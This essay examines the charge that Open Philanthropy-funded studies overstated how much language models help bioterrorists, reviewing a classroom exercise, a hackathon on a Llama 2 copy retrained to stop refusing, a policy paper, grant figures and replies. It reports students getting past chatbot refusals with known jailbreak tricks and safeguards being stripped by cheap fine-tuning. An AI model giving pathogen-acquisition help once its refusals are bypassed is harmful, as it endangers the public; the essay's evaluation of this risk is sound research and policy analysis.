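# The charge that Open Philanthropy-funded research exaggerated the risk of AI-aided bioterrorism

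## The 2023 studies and the debate over open-weight models

In *Propaganda or Science*, posted on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that the studies cited in favor of keeping powerful AI models closed gave no good evidence that such models would help bioterrorists. 1a3orn added that Open Philanthropy had funded almost all of the bad papers.

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 ran only on computers that the company controlled, while Meta and several smaller groups let anyone download their models. Legislators were starting to ask whether downloads should continue as models improved. One of the most serious reasons for stopping them was that a model might guide someone through making a biological weapon.

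The dispute is mostly about how much a model adds to what people can already do without it. A model that answers a dangerous question adds nothing if a search engine answers it just as well. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. "Marginal risk" is the risk a model adds to what the internet, books and other tools already make possible.

### Open weights and safeguards

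A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how an input, such as a question, becomes an output. Anyone who has the weights, a description of the model's architecture and some easily written code has a working copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Most texts from 2023 call such models "open source", but the term is imprecise. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a prominent open-weight model of that year, excludes commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a restriction that a true open-source licence could not include. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) disregard licences on the ground that people planning mass harm will not worry about breaching one.

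With a closed model, users send their questions to the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, close an account, fix a flaw for everybody at once, or switch the model off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

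Meta could not do the same to Llama 2, because the copies are on other people's machines. A developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a user who valued the dangerous capability has good reason to keep the old one. Limiting downloads to approved people offers only weak protection. Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and the weights leaked onto the internet within a week.

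Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A filter is extra code wrapped around the model, and someone running a private copy can leave it out. Refusals learned in training are stored in the weights, but further training (fine-tuning) can change them, just as it can adapt a model to legal work or another language. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect customers' training data. It cannot do so when people fine-tune a model on their own machines, and Seger and colleagues knew of no reliable way to prevent misuse there.

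Cost also offers little protection. They estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while renting the hardware to run it cost about $4 an hour. Three years later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, put the cost of removing the safeguards from a much more capable Chinese model at a few thousand dollars.

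### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In the announcement, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

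Much of that money goes to causes unrelated to AI or pandemics, including malaria vaccine trials, campaigns for farm animals and work against lead poisoning. But the organisation has also funded AI safety since 2015, early enough to claim credit for getting the field going, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness is another of its established causes. A study of whether chatbots help bioterrorists falls under both.

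Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, how little other donors give to them, and how much funding can achieve. It estimates the effect of each grant when it can. It cites reducing the probability of a bioterrorism catastrophe as a goal that is too hard to measure this way, and says it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison in such cases. Research on the size of the risk is therefore useful to the funder as well as to legislators.

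### The classroom exercise and the hackathon

The two experiments at the centre of the dispute both came from the circle of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT's Media Lab and a co-founder of SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that works to protect against pandemics. Esvelt came to the subject from a wider concern about pandemics. A paper of his from 2022 is subtitled "Preparing for a future in which thousands can release new pandemics", and LLMs looked like one way that could happen.

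*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the first experiment, which took up one hour of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. "Dual-use" means usable for good or for harm. The researchers divided students and instructors into three groups of three or four. None of the participants had graduate-level training in the sciences, though they had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. Their task was to get chatbots to walk them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. Each group had one computer with access to GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open models, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices.

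At the end of the hour, each group reported what it had found and how hard it had been to get answers from the chatbots, and the paper is based on those reports. Soice and colleagues call the study a "qualitative classroom exercise". They did not register a plan in advance, repeat prompts, score the results numerically or keep detailed records.

The groups got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and answers about each stage up to acquisition. Two groups met only occasional refusals, which they bypassed with tricks already circulating online, and the third met none.

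Soice and colleagues concluded from this that LLMs would put agents capable of causing a pandemic within many people's reach "as soon as they are credibly identified". They also wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and that none of the four pathogens was especially likely to work for causing one deliberately. They attributed this mainly to how little the public literature reveals about plausible agents, and much less to weak models or strong safeguards. The alarming conclusion therefore depends on a forecast that scientists will identify more dangerous agents and publish what they find.

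They wanted outside experts to evaluate any new model larger than GPT-3 before the public got access, developers to drop the most dangerous publications from training data (under 1% of the biomedical database PubMed, by a preliminary estimate), and all companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They did not propose a ban on open weights.

The second experiment, which Esvelt's group made public in October 2023, was specifically about open weights. Hackathon participants tried to find out how to obtain and release the virus that caused a past pandemic. They put openly malicious questions side by side to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with its safeguards in place and to a copy, nicknamed "Spicy", that had been retrained to stop refusing. Esvelt had drawn up a checklist of the information required, and the team checked the chat logs to see how much of it participants had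 obtained.

The safeguarded version mostly refused, while the Spicy version gave some participants nearly all of the key information. In this work, which Open Philanthropy funded, Esvelt's group concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however carefully the developer had trained the models to refuse. The group allowed that existing models had arguably not reached the point where open release did more harm than good. It proposed a rule borrowed from the nuclear industry, under which developers who release weights or fail to secure them would be liable for catastrophic damage, whoever causes it, and would have to carry insurance.

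Neither experiment had an internet-only control group, meaning participants given the same task with web access but no AI model. The hackathon compared a model with safeguards to the same model without them, which is a fair test of whether retraining removes refusals but doesn't measure how the same people would have done with a search engine. Esvelt's group foresaw this objection and replied that ease of access matters in itself. In the classroom exercise, students had search engines available throughout, so it is impossible to tell, even informally, which of their answers came from the chatbots. Most of those chatbots were closed, so the exercise is evidence about LLMs in general more than about the case for keeping weights private.

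### The policy paper

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the paper whose citations 1a3orn went through, has twenty-two authors and came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The paper covers the risk of biological weapons alongside cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and surveillance. Seger and colleagues cited the classroom exercise, statements from AI companies and other papers to support the claim that such models may reduce the expertise needed for dangerous biology. The hackathon came too late for them to cite.

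Seger and colleagues doubted that openness would favour defenders in AI as it mostly has in ordinary software. Publishing software code exposes flaws, but they are usually easy to fix, and automatic updates deliver the fix to everyone. They argued that AI developers often cannot tell where in a model a bad behaviour comes from, that repairs tend to be partial, and that repairs do not reach copies already downloaded. They called their conclusion tentative because the balance between attack and defence will vary by model and use.

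They also discussed the benefits of openness at length. Outsiders can examine an open model for faults, academics can do safety research on it, and small companies can build products without a large developer's permission. They argued that staged release, special access for auditors and researchers, and downloads restricted to vetted recipients could provide some of these benefits at less risk.

There were five recommendations:

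1. Developers and governments should accept that open release will be too dangerous for some very capable models, at least at first.
2. A rigorous risk assessment should come before any decision to release, and it should cover what others could turn the model into by fine-tuning.
3. Developers should consider less risky alternatives that keep some of the benefits.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out together which components of a model are safe to publish, and when.
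5. Governments should oversee open models and, where the stakes are high enough, enforce safety measures through liability law, licensing or fines.

1a3orn summarised the paper by Seger and colleagues as a case for banning powerful open-source LLMs, which is stronger than what the paper says. In a footnote, Seger and colleagues say they are neither claiming that existing models are already too risky nor making any prediction about the next generation. Elsewhere they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to bring about some extreme risks. This is consistent with the footnote if read as a precaution, but a legislator reading quickly might well take it for a forecast.

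### US policy on open weights

Legal restrictions on open-weight models were a real possibility at the time. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights and to report back with recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, handled the work and received 332 comments.

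NTIA published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), on 30 July 2024. The agency judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technologies, including closed models. It found too little evidence to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict currently available models and to improve its ability to monitor risks, for instance by tracking how long open models take to match the best closed ones. The government could restrict access to models if the evidence changed. For biological risks, NTIA (2024) also mentioned in a fact sheet the option of restricting access to material components. The agency admitted that if the government waited for evidence, proof of danger might emerge only after someone had developed or released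 a dangerous model.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but federal policy has stayed fairly permissive. After an executive order of 2 June 2026 on catastrophic AI risks, the White House drew up a voluntary scheme for vetting advanced models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), citing three unnamed people, report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that open-weight models are exempt. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption is for American companies' models and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The scheme concerns cybersecurity, and by then biology hardly figured in Washington's arguments over open weights.

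Those arguments are largely about China. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, and in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading ones trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. A limit on what American companies publish would not apply to the Chinese models. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026) calls it the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. As of October there was no blanket ban on the Chinese models, Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight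 Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

In July, thirty-two companies and associations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, also asked policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace, as Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal to lawmakers in early December, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

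The main proposal in the other direction is a Senate draft, reported in September, that would put a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government would have to use this power before an open-weight model's release, because it could not block the model afterwards. The two House committees that warned in November that safeguards could be stripped cheaply did not ask American developers to keep their weights private. The first group of recommendations in the House Homeland Security Committee's report, headed "Build the American Alternative", is meant to address the lack of an American open-weight model that can compete on price and performance.

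## The critics' case: citations without evidence, and one funder

A ban on open-weight models looked much closer in autumn 2023 than it does now. One commenter under *Propaganda or Science* thought it quite possible that the government would ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years because of biological risk. 1a3orn told another commenter that the post was a critique of the state of the argument, in which people kept pointing out things that would be true even if open models were completely harmless. The post does not argue that such models are safe.

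### Two tests for the evidence

1a3orn set two minimum conditions for treating bioterrorism as a reason to ban open models. One is evidence that models supply, or will supply, information that people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. For example, stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder achieves nothing if the explanation is in encyclopedias.

The other condition is that missing information must be a significant part of what stops attackers, which 1a3orn called the blocker principle. The post gave atomic bombs as a comparison. The chief obstacle to building one is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. For biological weapons, the obstacle might be materials, production or testing. If lack of knowledge is only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove no more than that. 1a3orn cited a paper in which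 a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that developing a weapon is a far bigger obstacle than learning the basics, and was puzzled that the forums where people worry most about bioterrorism had never discussed it.

The percentages are a little misleading. An attacker has to get past every obstacle, so the chances multiply. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten knows enough, and one in a thousand of those manages everything else. Then one in 10,000 succeeds. A model that gave every would-be attacker the knowledge would raise this to one in 1,000 (assuming the newly informed are as able as the rest), even though knowledge was by far the easier part. If nine in ten already knew enough, the same model would raise the success rate by only about 11%. The relevant number is therefore the share of attackers who fail because they lack knowledge. 1a3orn's complaint still holds,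 because none of the cited studies estimated that share.

Even a model that failed both tests might be worth having. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and 1a3orn argued that if open models sped up cures for several cancers, the benefit could outweigh the harm of a hundred such attacks. The choice of anthrax favors this argument, because Esvelt's group was worried about agents that spread from person to person, which anthrax does not.

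### The citations in the policy paper

1a3orn then followed every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger and colleagues, treating the paper as a proxy for the evidence in general. 1a3orn's stated reason was that many AI policy people had praised it. A commenter noticed that the post linked to praise from four people, all of them co-authors, but thought the paper was probably an acceptable proxy anyway.

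Some of the citations are background. Two papers describe systems in which GPT-4 plans and carries out chemistry, one of them using 17 tools designed by human experts. 1a3orn doubted that anyone able to set up such a system would need the model. Another citation is a chairperson's statement from a meeting convened by Helena Biosecurity, part of the think tank Helena. It is mostly about narrow AI systems rather than general-purpose models, and it cites governments more than scientists. Seger and colleagues used it to support a sentence about "pressing concerns". The statement shows that people were concerned, but it adds no evidence about language models.

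A second group of citations is to material from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 1a3orn found that some of them stretched their sources. Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks, for the claim that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds. The only matching passage 1a3orn could find is about compounds already "publicly available online", which if anything suggests that the model adds little to what is already on the internet. The policy paper also mentions a tester who got GPT-4 to order a novel molecule. That tester had connected the model to four specialised tools and written a long prompt, and the chemicals resembled a cancer drug.

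1a3orn considers Anthropic's statements the best evidence in the set. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of the company's models. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with internet access alone, that the effect was probably small in 2023, and that serious risk might be two to three years away. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress much the same.

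This does address substitution, but Anthropic published the conclusion without the data. 1a3orn asked what "small" meant, whether the advantage would survive if the bad actor also had textbooks and journal subscriptions, and whether the experts had spent another 150 hours trying to find the same things online. 1a3orn conceded that the statements are "more than zero evidence", but compared relying on them to relying on "I know a guy who said this, and he seemed pretty smart". The comparison is harsh given the 150 hours of expert testing, but outsiders could not check what the testing found, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

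One of the two remaining scientific papers, Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, reports no experiments. It describes ways language models might aid misuse, such as tutoring people or troubleshooting their laboratory work, and suggests that a chatbot might have corrected mistakes made by past weapons programmes. Sandbrink left open how much better models are than search engines at teaching such topics, called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for careful experiments. Seger and colleagues cited the paper for the claim that capable models could make known biological weapons easier for non-experts to get. Although they wrote "could", a reader would expect the cited paper to offer more support than a call for research.

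The other is the one-hour MIT classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, and many of the citations lead back to it. Seger and colleagues cited it twice, and Sandbrink and the Helena statement cited it too, so three of the policy paper's apparently separate sources rest partly on the same exercise. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, cited it elsewhere for the unqualified prediction that AIs "will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism". Soice and colleagues had been more cautious about existing chatbots.

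1a3orn did a few web searches and found most of the alarming information easily. The searches show how little effort the researchers would have needed to try a controlled experiment, though neither the searches nor the original study was one.

### Could the experiments have come out the other way?

The post's deeper objection is that a study gives no evidence for a conclusion unless it also risks finding evidence against it. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Students with chatbots and search engines will come back with a list of pathogens whether chatbots make the task much easier or add nothing, so the list doesn't show which is true.

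I would be wrong to say, though, that nothing in these studies could have gone the other way.

If the chatbots had refused every request or got the biology wrong, that would have been evidence against the worry. Their success is therefore slight evidence for it, because it shows that the models had the information and that safeguards did not reliably stop them from giving it out. But it does not show that a model helped anyone more than a search engine would have, which is what the policy paper needed to show.

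### The hackathon paper and its second version

The hackathon paper came out while 1a3orn was writing the post, and 1a3orn reviewed it there as an extra test of the field. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) say they compiled their checklist from online resources and scientific publications, so experts could certainly find the information without a model. The study had no internet-only control group, so nobody knows how much of that information a non-expert would have found without a model.

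None of the 17 participants got everything they needed, though one came very close. When participants missed something, the researchers questioned the retrained model themselves and got the answer each time, but they had the checklist and knew what to ask. They also reported that participants lost considerable time to the model's invented facts and references, so it may have been no more useful than a search engine.

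Gopal and colleagues argued that ease of access matters in itself. 1a3orn replied with a thought experiment in which nobody had invented good web search until 2020. Someone could then take the paper's paragraph about language models simplifying information for non-experts, replace "LLMs" with "Google search", and have an equally good argument for outlawing search engines. The parallel shows that ease of access can't justify a ban until someone measures it, though it doesn't prove that models are harmless.

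The paper's main claim was about future models, which the team simulated by extrapolating from Llama 2. 1a3orn thought such a theoretical argument should stand on its own, and called the experiment "a cloud of unrelated empiricism" around it.

On 1 November 2023, days after the first version, the team posted a second. In the title, "the weights of large language models" became "the weights of future large language models", and in the abstract, "advanced foundation models" became "future, more capable foundation models". These edits make the claim clearer without really changing it, since the first abstract already said that future models would be more capable.

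Another change, about the model's virology training, bothered 1a3orn more. The team had given its retrained Llama 2 further training on published virology papers, and critics including 1a3orn objected that the paper then blamed the model for information that came from openly available papers. The second version says that this training did not appreciably increase the model's accuracy or capabilities, but it reports no experiment comparing the model with and without it. The team had tested earlier models before the event and may have had informal grounds for the statement, but a reader can't check them.

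1a3orn mischievously concluded that if training on virology papers adds so little, developers could safely release a model by leaving virology out of it. This doesn't follow, because the extra training cost about $20 and Llama 2 evidently knew a fair amount of virology already. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that had never seen any.

Critics also disputed the remedy. 1a3orn wrote throughout of banning or criminalising open models, whereas Gopal and colleagues proposed liability and compulsory insurance. A critic in the comments thought this would amount to a ban, because a similar rule for open-source software in 1995 would have stopped almost all of it from being released. That depends on the threshold for liability, which the proposal sets at catastrophes on roughly the scale of Covid-19. A model with no feasible way of causing one would cost nothing to insure, provided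 its developer could convince an insurer of that.

### The grants

The charge against Open Philanthropy starts from a diagram in *Propaganda or Science* that marks in blue the organisations Open Philanthropy had funded. The post puts their total funding at tens of millions of dollars or more, although its individual figures add up to about $11 million. Public grant records show nearly twice that $11 million for the same recipients.

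| Recipient | Figure in the post | Grant records to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | about $1.4 million | $1,420,937 |
| Helena | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Jonas Sandbrink | $77,000 | $77,000, paid to another organisation |
| Center for AI Safety | at least $4 million | $12,485,288 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | at least $5 million | $6,057,332 |

The first two figures match those in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio Biosecurity Research* and *Helena Health Security Policy*. The third needs correcting because Open Philanthropy directed the $77,000 to the Centre for Effective Altruism to pay for a research assistant for Sandbrink.

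The Center for AI Safety received far more than the post's minimum. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* page records $5,160,000 in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* entries for 2023 add $1,433,000 in February for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and prizes, $4,025,729 in April, and $1,866,559 in October. The October grant was an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, so the funder was already winding down its support when the post appeared.

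The total for the Centre for the Governance of AI comes from the five earliest grants in Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* list. The amount listed for the largest grant changed after 1a3orn wrote. Open Philanthropy listed it as $1.5 million after an update in March 2024, and Good Ventures lists it as $3 million after another in July. With the lower amount, the total would be about $4.6 million, so "at least 5 million" may have been slightly too high at the time.

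The post's totals leave out funding more closely connected to the experiments. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,648,881 to the MIT Media Lab for research led by Esvelt, after an earlier grant of $1 million. Four more grants, worth $451,571, supported another organisation's collaboration with Esvelt's group. According to Open Philanthropy's *Michael Specter* page, Specter, a co-author of the classroom study, received $110,000 to teach two courses. Together these come to about $4.2 million.

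Most of this money was not for studying chatbots. The larger MIT grant was mainly for detecting biological threats early, and several of the biggest grants were for general support. The most direct link is the funding of the hackathon. Still, the people who ran the two experiments and the institute that published the policy paper all received money from the same donor, and a legislator reading the citations could not easily have noticed this. Open Philanthropy recommended another $4 million for SecureBio in November 2024.

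1a3orn offered two explanations. In the first, Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open models raise the risk, but through an oversight paid for experiments that couldn't answer the question. Policy papers then overstated the results, and groups recommended bans based on them, without anybody intending it. In the second, Open Philanthropy "got what they paid for and what they wanted", which was science just good enough for a footnote in a paper whose conclusion was decided in advance. 1a3orn added that the truth might lie between the two, since what organisations do is rarely fully intentional.

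The grant records can't show which explanation is right, because the payments would look the same under either. Showing that the funder bought a conclusion would require evidence such as the grant terms or correspondence about study design, and 1a3orn had neither. The charge of carelessness requires only that the funder paid for an experiment without a control group, as it did with the hackathon.

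The accusation soon reached Open Philanthropy's own supporters. Open Philanthropy is a major donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. On the movement's forum, a commenter under *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* called the funding claim far more important than the scientific one, arguing that either explanation would make Open Philanthropy unworthy of the movement's support. The commenter was not sure whether 1a3orn was right, but thought it wrong not to discuss the claim.

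In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that this network would draw Congress's attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind technology companies sooner. The story was about staffing, so it is evidence of the funder's reach in Washington but has no bearing on whether any experiment was sound.

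### Criticism from other researchers

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues formalised the substitution test as six steps for assessing a claimed misuse of open models. An analyst first identifies the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to several kinds of misuse, including bioweapons and cyberattacks, and found existing research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk.

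Their framework requires more than 1a3orn's two tests because it also accounts for defences. If every DNA supplier screened its orders, for example, the same chatbot answer would be less dangerous. The framework also makes it easy to see what the hackathon lacked, since Gopal and colleagues described a threat in detail but skipped the comparison with existing tools.

At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues similarly concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biorisk, given the models of the time. Like 1a3orn, they were judging the evidence, and they wanted more rigorous methods because they expected capabilities to grow. Their verdict on the models is now two years old, and models have improved greatly since.

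Another criticism is that AI may become dangerous in biology, but language models may be the wrong target for restrictions. A commenter on 1a3orn's post cited Esvelt's own view that the literature contains no virus especially likely to cause a pandemic if released. If so, a catastrophic attack would probably require a new virus, and the danger would come from biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to design molecules or organisms. Governments could restrict those tools without restricting open language models.

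That separation is getting harder to maintain. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who co-wrote the 2023 policy paper, expects people to send biological questions to AI agents that will run specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Most of the design tools are open and have no safeguards.

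## The replies from Esvelt, his co-authors and others

Kevin Esvelt seems never to have replied directly to *Propaganda or Science*, but one of his co-authors on the hackathon paper did, in the comments under the post. Posting as a_g and not speaking for the whole team, the co-author agreed that a control group using Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had considered one beforehand but decided against it for "various reasons", which a_g did not specify. The co-author also agreed that the paper does not show that the open-weight models of 2023 significantly raised the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts.

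1a3orn had called the experiment irrelevant to a claim about future models. a_g thought this was "not an unreasonable criticism" and said the team could perhaps have made the same case without a hackathon. But a_g thought the point would have been less clear to policymakers if only experts, who already knew the route, had queried the model. This partly supports 1a3orn's view that the work was closer to advocacy than to science, because a demonstration can make a point clear to legislators but can't establish whether it is true without a comparison.

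The co-author also gave evidence for the second version's statement that extra training on virology papers had made little difference. The team had compared the retrained model with an ordinary Llama 2 whose refusals they had bypassed with prompts alone, a comparison that should have been in the paper. The retrained model revealed hardly any more information, which surprised the team because they had expected the training to help a lot.

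Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio but not on the study, wrote in a personal post that the paper shifted between two claims. The first is that anybody can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, which he thought the hackathon showed pretty well. The second is that existing models, once stripped, already help people get the key information for causing a pandemic. Kaufman wanted a follow-up with a control group to test the second claim. He guessed that people without a model would do quite a bit worse, though the chance of that was 17% on a prediction market he cited.

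By February 2024 Esvelt had accepted the point about existing models. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), who had all worked on the hackathon paper, wrote in a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk". They cited new studies by OpenAI and the think tank RAND, both with control groups that had only the internet, and added that models were advancing rapidly.

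### Present and future models

a_g maintained that the paper's main point survived these concessions. Future open models will know more and make up less, so they will make pathogens easier to get. Defenders of the policy paper by Seger and colleagues made a similar argument, pointing to its footnote about not claiming that existing models were too risky.

1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between present and future models, but replied that the footnote, taken literally, reduced the policy paper to little more than a point everyone accepts, that developers shouldn't release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. 1a3orn also couldn't see why Seger and colleagues made such specific recommendations, like having NIST issue guidance on what is safe to release, if they really had no view about the next generation of models.

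One commenter was frustrated that open-source advocates kept attacking a claim about current systems that "nobody serious" was making. Another replied that one of the hackathon paper's authors had said that same week that Llama 2's release had harmed everyone on Earth, apparently by raising biological risk. Someone from the AI safety community had disputed that statement, but the confusion had not started with the critics.

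Developers have good reason to test models before release, since nobody can recall a public model. But neither that fact nor a single experiment on Llama 2 establishes which model should be the first to stay closed. Running the same controlled experiment on each new generation of models would at least have shown whether uplift was growing.

### Models as tutors

a_g's main disagreement was with 1a3orn's substitution test, the requirement that a model supply information people can't easily get elsewhere. a_g thought this missed why people use language models, which is that they are "basically cheap domain experts". As a newcomer to a synthetic biology laboratory, a_g had rarely needed to ask how to hold a pipette. The usual questions were about which method would show whether an experiment had worked, and a senior graduate student answered them. A model could now do that. Another commenter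 compared this to programming, where someone can spend hours learning online how to build a web application or simply ask ChatGPT to build it.

1a3orn doubted that a tutor in making plagues would be much more useful than a tutor in biotechnology, because nearly every harmful question has an innocent version, and anyone who can't think of one probably couldn't make a weapon even with help. A second critic pointed out that closed models answer such questions too, so keeping weights private would not keep people from getting answers. a_g thought that checking customers' identities and adding safeguards to hosted models could deal with a significant part of the risk. These measures might catch people who ask harmful questions openly, but they would do much less about the ordinary laboratory questions that a_g had described as the important ones.

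Easy access might also change how many people try. Jonas Sandbrink had argued that if AI assistants make laboratory work look achievable, more groups will attempt it and one is more likely to succeed. 1a3orn asked why chatbots in particular would create this impression, when YouTube, textbooks and community laboratories could do the same. This is a fair question, but ordinary uplift experiments can't answer it. Researchers tell every participant to attempt the task, so they can't measure whether chatbots change how many people would attempt it unprompted.

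The co-author then asked whether people who were confident that language models won't help bioterrorists would also bet that the models will have almost no effect on drug development or general biology over the next three to ten years. Anyone who wouldn't, the co-author argued, should explain why weapons research is different. a_g also noted that the post speculated about open models speeding up cancer cures but judged the danger by what models could do in 2023.

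1a3orn accepted this as a reasonable criticism and gave two answers. The first was that specialised biological models would probably do far more for research than language models would. The second was that language models might speed up laboratory work in the generic way that Excel does, and that if everybody's work went 40% faster, including terrorists', the world would probably be better off. The second answer assumes that language models only make people faster. It doesn't cover someone who could not have finished at all without a tutor, and one success with a contagious agent could do more harm than a great many slightly quicker drug trials would prevent.

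Another supporter of open models thought "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" was a losing argument, because AI is becoming useful for most things. Paper and electric light are useful for most things too, so this commenter wanted evidence that AI helps with weapons more than with everything else. Somebody replied that the better comparison is between attack and defence, which is closer to what a government would need to know.

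### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A SecureBio employee who was funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that none of the papers showed existing models increasing the risk, but thought 1a3orn had left out information hazards, which are true information that could help someone do harm if published. The employee said that people who work on biological risk often base their views partly on things they can't share, so their published arguments look weaker than their full reasons. The employee admitted that this makes errors hard to catch, since someone's view may rest on a secret example they have misunderstood.

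1a3orn agreed that the problem was real and unfortunate, but wrote that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. 1a3orn said it should state what would prove it wrong, and pay people who disagree with it to work on joint studies. The employee liked this suggestion but didn't think secrecy was so extraordinary, since laws on spying and nuclear secrets often rest on what intelligence agencies know.

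But secrecy doesn't explain the missing control group, because researchers can publish how many items on a checklist each group found without publishing the checklist. The hackathon team had withheld most of the details, and a_g said a control group might still be possible afterwards for that reason, since participants couldn't look up the answers in the paper.

### Liability or a ban

Several commenters objected that the hackathon paper had called for liability and insurance, not a ban. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, one sceptic replied that insured developers would attract lawsuits whether or not they were at fault, because the policy would prove both that they knew of a risk and that they could pay. Another asked whether the same rule should apply to people who publish books.

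The defence is accurate about the paper, but Esvelt and colleagues considered going further three months later. In a comment to NIST, they recommended testing models both with safeguards and with the safeguards removed. If a model fell below a danger threshold with safeguards but above it without them, they wrote, possible standards might include not allowing its developer to release the weights. This would ban some open models, but the ban would depend on a test result, which is roughly what 1a3orn had wanted before any restrictions.

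### Replies about the money

Commenters, rather than Open Philanthropy itself, answered the charge about funding. One, who had worked for a year and a half at a research organisation supported by Open Philanthropy, could remember only one project that the funder had suggested, and guessed that the funder had never asked its grantees to study open models and biological risk. Another thought the cause was careless deference, with people in AI safety accepting headline results about biology because the subject was outside their field. This commenter admitted doing some of this.

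Grantees' freedom makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy ordered particular results. It doesn't rule out bias, because a funder can choose people who already share its worries.

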